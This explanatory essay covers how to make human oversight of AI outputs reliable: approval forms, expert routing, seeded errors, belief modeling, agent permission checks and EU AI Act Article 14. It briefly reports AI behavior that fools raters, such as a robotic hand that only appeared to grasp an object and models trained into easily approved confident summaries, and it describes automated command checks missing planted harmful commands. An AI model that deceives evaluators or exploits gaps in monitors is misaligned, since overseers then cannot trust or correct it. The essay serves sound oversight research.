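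An approval form can have raters record the basis for their approval. For the sentence "The statement is admissible under an exception to the hearsay rule," a rater could record whether they worked through the rule, found the answer in a source, relied on the model or thought the sentence sounded right. The developer would then count only the first two kinds of approval as checks. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, propose a similar prompt for high-stakes decisions: "what assumption does this approval rest on?"

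Raters may answer such questions wrongly because, as Kominsky and Keil found, people mistake other people's knowledge for their own. A rater who expects the developer to discard approvals based on trust also has a reason to claim she checked. It is therefore better to ask for something another person can verify, such as which exception applies and which fact satisfies it. If a rater writes "excited utterance" but can't name a startling event, she learns that she can't judge the sentence.

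If the extra questions take a minute per answer, they add about 17 hours to a review of 1,000 answers. Raters in a hurry may also paste in the same response each time or have a chatbot write one. McClune (2026), in *AI’s human in the loop means you*, cites a report that several contractors who graded answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to do the work.

### Abstaining and routing

A rater who can't judge an answer should be able to refer it to someone who can. Google's contractors removed this option in 2024, which created a risk that uninformed ratings would outvote informed ones. But referral works only if raters recognize what they can't judge and don't lose money by referring it. A developer could pay the same for a referral as for a verdict, and could identify raters who refer everything by including some answers that every rater should be able to judge.

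A program can also decide which answers go to experts, so that less depends on raters judging their own knowledge. It can sort answers by type of claim, by the model's confidence (as in the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues), or by whether a second model disagrees. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) found that a model of the same size from a different family detected errors on MMLU exam questions as well as a much stronger model did, but that stronger models did better on open-ended trivia questions. Running a second model is a cheap way to find doubtful legal answers, but if both models make the same mistake, the answer never reaches a lawyer.

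For that reason, people should also review a random sample of the answers that the program didn't flag. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated something similar for a food-assistance program in the United States. When people reviewed only cases flagged by AI, 21 jurisdictions met their accuracy target if the AI flagged every error it was assumed able to detect, and 17 if it flagged only 60% of them. Adding ordinary reviews of other cases raised those numbers to 27 and 25. Outside the simulation, too, ordinary review can find errors that the AI has missed.

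### Splitting an answer into parts

Different people can check different parts of some answers. In an answer about an injury claim, a lawyer can check the law and a physician can check the diagnosis. Even a lay rater can check parts of an answer about hearsay, such as whether it quotes Rule 801 correctly and reports the facts of the case accurately. In Virk and Liu's small experiment, people noticed a hidden choice more often when the explanation was divided into steps.

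However, each part may be right even though the exception doesn't fit the statement, so someone still has to check how the parts connect. If the model does the splitting, it may also leave out the step that most needs checking.

*Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to use experts who can't answer the whole question. A cardiologist may be able to rule out heart disease without knowing what is wrong with the patient. In this method, each of *K* possible answers belongs to a different field. The developer picks one field at random and asks its expert whether that answer is correct. Usually the expert says no, and the developer checks whether the model avoided the rejected answer.

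Suppose there are four options and the model avoided the rejected one 90% of the time. Its accuracy is lower than 90%, because a wrong answer still avoids the rejected option two times out of three. If *K* is the number of options and *q* is the share of questions on which the model avoided the rejected option, the estimated accuracy is (*K* − 1)*q* − (*K* − 2). In this example, that is 3 × 0.9 − 2, or 70%.

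Each rejection contains less information than a full answer, so the developer needs 1 + (*K* − 2)/*A* times as many judgments to get an equally precise estimate, where *A* is the model's accuracy. In the example, that is almost four times as many. The method also magnifies the experts' mistakes, so a drop in *q* from 90% to 88% lowers the estimate from 70% to 64%. Yin and colleagues tested the method on medical and financial benchmarks and used the estimates to improve AI systems. But it measures a model's accuracy over many questions, so a developer can't use it to decide whether to approve a particular answer.

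### Showing sources without a verdict

Reviewers can also judge the evidence without seeing the model's conclusion. For Arthur's remark, the form would show the facts, the text of Rule 801 and the question "Is this hearsay?" A program would then compare the reviewer's verdict with the model's. Her agreement is stronger evidence this way because she can't have copied the model's verdict.

The evidence for this is mixed. In the study by Jain and colleagues, the benefit of quotations mostly disappeared with more experienced raters. In Berger's datasets, independent judgments beat AI-advised ones overall, but not when the AI was wrong. Hiding the verdict also loses some of the model's benefit when it is right, and the model still affects the outcome if it chooses which sources people see.

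Developers could also show reviewers arguments for both answers, as Recchia and colleagues did in their first experiment. This gave no overall advantage, but people were more accurate on the questions the model had got wrong. A developer who mainly wants to catch errors might accept that trade.

### Measuring deference and missed errors

The reversal test measures how far reviewers follow the model's verdicts. The method worked well with Braisby's students, but they weren't judging AI outputs. Its main drawback is the number of judgments it requires. If half of the reviewers see each verdict, estimating the difference in approval rates to within 10 percentage points takes about 192 judgments under each verdict, or 384 in all. The developer must also keep these judgments out of the training data, since some of the displayed verdicts are deliberately wrong.

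A seeded error is a known mistake placed among the items under review. It measures something more directly useful, the share of errors that reviewers catch. If reviewers catch a share *p* of all errors like the seeded ones, the number of seeded errors needed for a margin of *m* at 95% confidence is approximately

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *m*²

The developer doesn't know *p* in advance but can use 0.5, the value at which *p*(1 − *p*) is largest. For a margin of 10 percentage points, the formula gives 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 96 seeded errors. Halving the margin takes four times as many.

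| Seeded errors | Margin if reviewers catch 50% | Margin if reviewers catch 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | ±20 points | ±16 points |
| 96 | ±10 points | ±8 points |
| 384 | ±5 points | ±4 points |

These margins describe a group's average. If ten lawyers each see about ten of the 96 errors, the margin for each lawyer is about 30 points, so the developer learns little about any individual. The formula also treats each catch as independent, but judgments by the same lawyer tend to be alike, so the true margin for the group is somewhat wider.

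A catch rate also depends on which errors the developer plants. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems review them. The best system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Together they caught 93, and the seven they missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) found that most systems caught more errors as the errors became more blatant. Human reviewers may differ from AI ones, but a developer who plants only obvious errors will probably overestimate how well they catch errors too. Planted legal errors should include missing conditions, because models' real legal errors often take that form.

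Seeding has other drawbacks. Experts have to write the errors, and the developer has to remove them before anyone relies on the answers. Mitchell and colleagues recommend seeded errors, which they call canaries, but warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance and that employers may use the data to judge performance. Reviewers might then learn to spot seeded errors instead of real ones. A developer could reduce this risk by using missed errors to train reviewers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training overseers on cases known to be wrong and making sure overriding the system doesn't harm their careers.

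### Comparing the result with deference

An oversight protocol should do better than accepting every answer from the model. To check whether it does, the developer needs a sample of answers that experts have marked as correct or incorrect, which can be expensive. The result also depends on how the model was trained. In the original definition of open consultancy, which Recchia and colleagues trace to Roger, developers train the model to make its chosen answer convincing. Most experiments skip this training, and even without it, researchers have found it hard to do reliably better than accepting every answer.

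When a model is usually right, even a useful reviewer may score below the baseline of accepting every answer. A developer should therefore report the share of false answers the reviewer catches and the share of true answers she rejects, as well as the total score. Whether she is worth having depends on how much worse it is to accept a false answer than to reject a true one.

### A protocol for 1,000 legal answers

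Suppose a model has produced 1,000 short answers about hearsay. As in the earlier example, 60% restate the rules and 40% apply them to a case. Ten of the 600 restatements and 90 of the 400 applications are false, so a reviewer who accepted every answer would be right 90% of the time.

A program sorts the answers into restatements and applications. Lay raters compare each restatement with the text of the rules and either approve it or refer it to a lawyer. Suppose they refer eight of the ten false restatements and 59 of the 590 true ones. Lawyers judge those 67 answers and all 400 applications. They read the facts and the rules and record their own verdict before they see the model's.

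Lawyers therefore receive 98 of the 100 false answers. If they catch 80% of false answers and wrongly reject 5% of true ones, they catch about 78 errors and reject about 18 true answers. About 96% of the final verdicts are then right, compared with 90% if every answer were accepted. If lawyers reviewed all 1,000 answers with the same accuracy, they would catch only about two more errors.

The developer also places 24 seeded errors among the restatements and 24 among the applications. This raises the share of false answers among the applications from 22.5% to 27%. Placing 96 there would measure the catch rate more precisely, but it would raise the share to 37.5%, and lawyers who meet errors that often may become unusually alert. After four batches of this size, the developer will have the 96 seeded errors needed for a margin of error of 10 percentage points.

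Finally, lawyers recheck 100 randomly chosen restatements that raters approved. The table is based on assumed times of 15 minutes per application, five per restatement and ten for writing each seeded error.

| Task | Lawyers' hours | Lay raters' hours |
|---|---|---|
| Check 600 restatements | | 50 |
| Judge 400 applications | 100 | |
| Judge 67 referred restatements | 5.6 | |
| Write 48 seeded errors | 8 | |
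| Review the seeded errors | 6 | 2 |
| Recheck 100 approved restatements | 8.3 | |
| Total | 128 | 52 |

Lawyers would need about 160 hours to review everything, with 24 seeded errors among the applications. Routing therefore saves 32 hours of lawyers' time and adds 52 hours of raters' time. At $150 an hour for lawyers and $30 for raters, the saving is about $3,200. It is fairly small because the applications, which lay raters can't judge, take most of the time. The saving would be larger for a set of answers with more restatements. A reversal test with 384 judgments by lawyers would take another 96 hours, so a developer would probably run one occasionally rather than with every batch.

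Lawyers' catch rate on seeded errors gives only an uncertain estimate of how many false answers they miss. If they catch 80% of the 24 seeded errors in the first batch, their true catch rate could be from about 64% to 96%, and they may have missed between four and 35 of the 98 false answers that reached them. After 96 seeded errors, with the same catch rate, the range for missed answers narrows to between about 12 and 27 per batch.

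The recheck of approved restatements is a weak test, because even if lawyers find no errors in 100, up to about 3% of the approved restatements could still be false. But the recheck would reveal a serious problem, such as a new version of the model that restates the rules much less accurately than the old one, or a program that mistakenly sorts many applications as restatements.

Whether lawyers should review a set of answers depends on how common errors are and how much damage an undetected error does. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) gives an example in which checking every line of a financial brief takes 27 minutes and an undetected error wastes ten hours. Checking saves time overall if more than 27/600, or 4.5%, of the briefs contain an error. In the hearsay example, lawyers would spend about 83 minutes reviewing applications for each error they caught, but more than six hours per error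 if they reviewed restatements directly. If an undetected error wasted five hours of work, they should review the applications and leave the restatements to someone whose time costs less.

The comparison with deference will change as the model improves. Suppose a later model gives 20 false answers in 1,000, two of them restatements. With the same reviewers, the protocol would still catch about 78% of the errors, but its verdicts would be right 97.4% of the time, compared with 98% for accepting every answer. Most of its mistakes would be true answers that lawyers had wrongly rejected. A second lawyer could review the rejections, which would number fewer than 40.

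### Interpreting a rater's marks through what she believes

These measures try to prevent or count mistaken approvals. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes learning from mistaken feedback instead. When raters approved the robotic hand that only seemed to grasp an object, they were wrong about what the hand had done but right that grasping was good. A developer who knew the raters believed the hand had grasped the object could reward real grasping.

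The proposal describes each output by its features, such as whether a program contains a security flaw. A rater places a value on each feature, and her score is the sum of these values, weighted by how strongly she believes each feature is present. This score is written ⟨*ε*, *R*⟩, where *ε* stands for the features she believes the output has and *R* for her values. The developer wants ⟨*λ*, *R*⟩, the score she would give if she saw the output correctly, where *λ* stands for the features it really has. To get it, the developer works out *R* from her scores and beliefs, then applies *R* to the real features.

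A reduced version of one of their examples uses three programs, all of which do what the user asked.

| Program | Security flaw | What the rater believes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | No flaw | 4 |
| B | Obvious | Flaw | −2 |
| C | Hidden | No flaw | 4 |

A developer who ignores the rater's beliefs sees two flawed programs with scores of −2 and 4. The best fit gives flawed programs their average, 1, so a flaw appears to lower the score by three points. A developer who knows that the rater missed the flaw in program C treats its score as one given to a sound program. A sound program then scores 4 and a flaw lowers the score by six points, so program C should have received −2.

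The correction depends on program B. Without it, the rater would never have knowingly scored a flawed program, and her marks would be compatible with any value for a flaw, even a positive one. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete if no such ambiguity remains. In practice, raters have to notice each kind of flaw sometimes, but not every instance of it.

The other assumptions are demanding. A rater's values must add up in this simple way, and her scores must follow consistently from her beliefs. The developer must also know what she believes about each output, or have a model that can represent those beliefs along with the real features. Lang and Forré suggest using a capable AI model's internal representations for this. To imitate the rater's beliefs, the developer might show the model only what she saw, instruct it to think like a typical human evaluator, or use an earlier, less capable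 version of it. They consider this the most speculative part of the proposal and note that a model told to imitate a person may change its answers without changing its internal representations. The work is theoretical and reports no experiments.

The proposal would help less with hearsay than with some other subjects. A developer already knows that the rater wants legal answers to be true but doesn't know whether the sentence about Arthur's remark is true, and the method requires a model that can already tell. The proposal could be more useful for judging whether an answer about fasting is harmful. Suppose a rater marks the answer harmless because she doesn't know that a three-day fast can be dangerous. A developer who could identify that gap in her knowledge would not conclude that she is unconcerned about danger. The developer wants to learn her values, and can get the medical facts from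 a physician or a reliable model.

### Whether people should judge actions or set limits

Even with better forms and seeded errors, it is still unsettled how much of an agent's work people should review. Mitchell and colleagues want developers to rebuild agent systems around the overseer's judgment. Others want people to set an agent's permissions and approve its plans, while automated checks handle individual actions. Anthropic's auto mode is an example of this second approach.

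The case for rebuilding oversight starts with an irony of automation that Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the less practice its operator gets, so she is least prepared when she has to intervene. Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing agents has the same effect, because users approve quickly, lose track of what the agent is doing and eventually lose the skill to judge it. If developers then train on those approvals, models learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to approve, which weakens oversight further.

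They propose interrupting this process at several points. A user might have to record her own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or confirm a consequential action separately. Organizations would schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks and have them regularly do the underlying work without AI. Organizations would also assign oversight to people who have the relevant expertise and don't benefit from approving the output, and stop rewarding overseers for volume. Some measures, such as rotation and deliberately planting errors for overseers to catch, keep working even when an overseer's judgment is poor.

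One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. One reply is that a search engine returns a document for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks her to authorize actions within a plan already under way. This difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt. The evidence for lasting harm is also thin, since it includes self-reports and an early study of brain activity during essay writing. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that most research on overseeing AI consists of conceptual arguments or controlled studies of artificial tasks.

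The case for having people set limits and review plans is that it uses their attention where their knowledge is most useful. A programmer may not recognize a dangerous command among 50 prompts, but she knows that nobody should delete anything on the shared server. She can write that rule once, when she has time to think, and a program can apply it to thousands of commands. Claude Code's users rejected far more plans than commands, which fits this view, and Anthropic's automated check blocked many more of the planted commands than testers did. This division of work between people and programs resembles the one between the Yang–Mills committee and Lean.

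But an automated check doesn't offer the guarantee that a proof checker does. Anthropic's check missed 11% of the planted commands, and nobody reviews a command that the check wrongly allows. A plan may also omit the step that causes harm, and Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that supervising a system from above scales well but is slow to reveal harm to individuals.

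Mitchell and colleagues also recommend limits on what agents may do, automated checks and reviewing related actions in batches, so the two sides disagree mainly about what to do with the decisions that remain. Many of the measures Mitchell and colleagues propose would help a person who has the relevant knowledge but is tired, hurried or out of practice, but would do little for a user who has never known which part of a command refers to the shared server, unless the organization gave the decision to someone else.

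Limits and automated checks therefore seem the better choice for routine commands, provided that qualified people review a sample of what the checks allow. Rare actions with serious consequences warrant a reviewer who knows the system and has time to think. A good test would be to plant the same harmful steps in plans and in individual commands, and compare how many of those steps reviewers catch per hour.

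### What Article 14 requires overseers to understand

European law also takes a position on what overseers should understand. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, in the consolidated text shown on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, covers systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Providers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. "As appropriate and proportionate", overseers must be able to:

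- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and monitor it for unexpected behavior
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely

For some systems that identify people remotely by biometric data, at least two competent people must separately confirm each identification before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

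These requirements are mostly about understanding the system rather than the subject of its output. A court clerk reviewing an AI's draft on the admissibility of evidence may know that the system sometimes misapplies rules and that people tend to trust it too much. She may also have the authority to reject the draft, and still be unable to tell that the system has misclassified Arthur's remark. Whether she can "correctly interpret" the output depends on whether interpreting a legal conclusion includes judging whether it is right. Article 14 doesn't settle this, although Article 26 requires organizations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

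According to the amending law published by EUR-Lex, the requirements will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems classed as high-risk because of their use, and from August 2, 2028 to those covered through product-safety law. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

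Article 14 also won't cover much of the approval discussed here. It concerns systems in use, so it doesn't directly govern the people who rate answers for training. An ordinary chatbot's answer about hearsay isn't automatically high-risk either. By contrast, the European Commission gives the example of a high-risk system that analyzes the facts and law of a case and drafts a judge's decision.

McClune complains that nobody explains how companies should provide competent oversight. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists awareness of over-reliance and a proper understanding of the system's limits among the parts of the requirement that a test would have to cover. The clerk's employer could use a questionnaire to find out whether she knows about over-reliance, but to find out whether she can resist it, the employer would need to give her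 drafts with known errors and count how many she approves.
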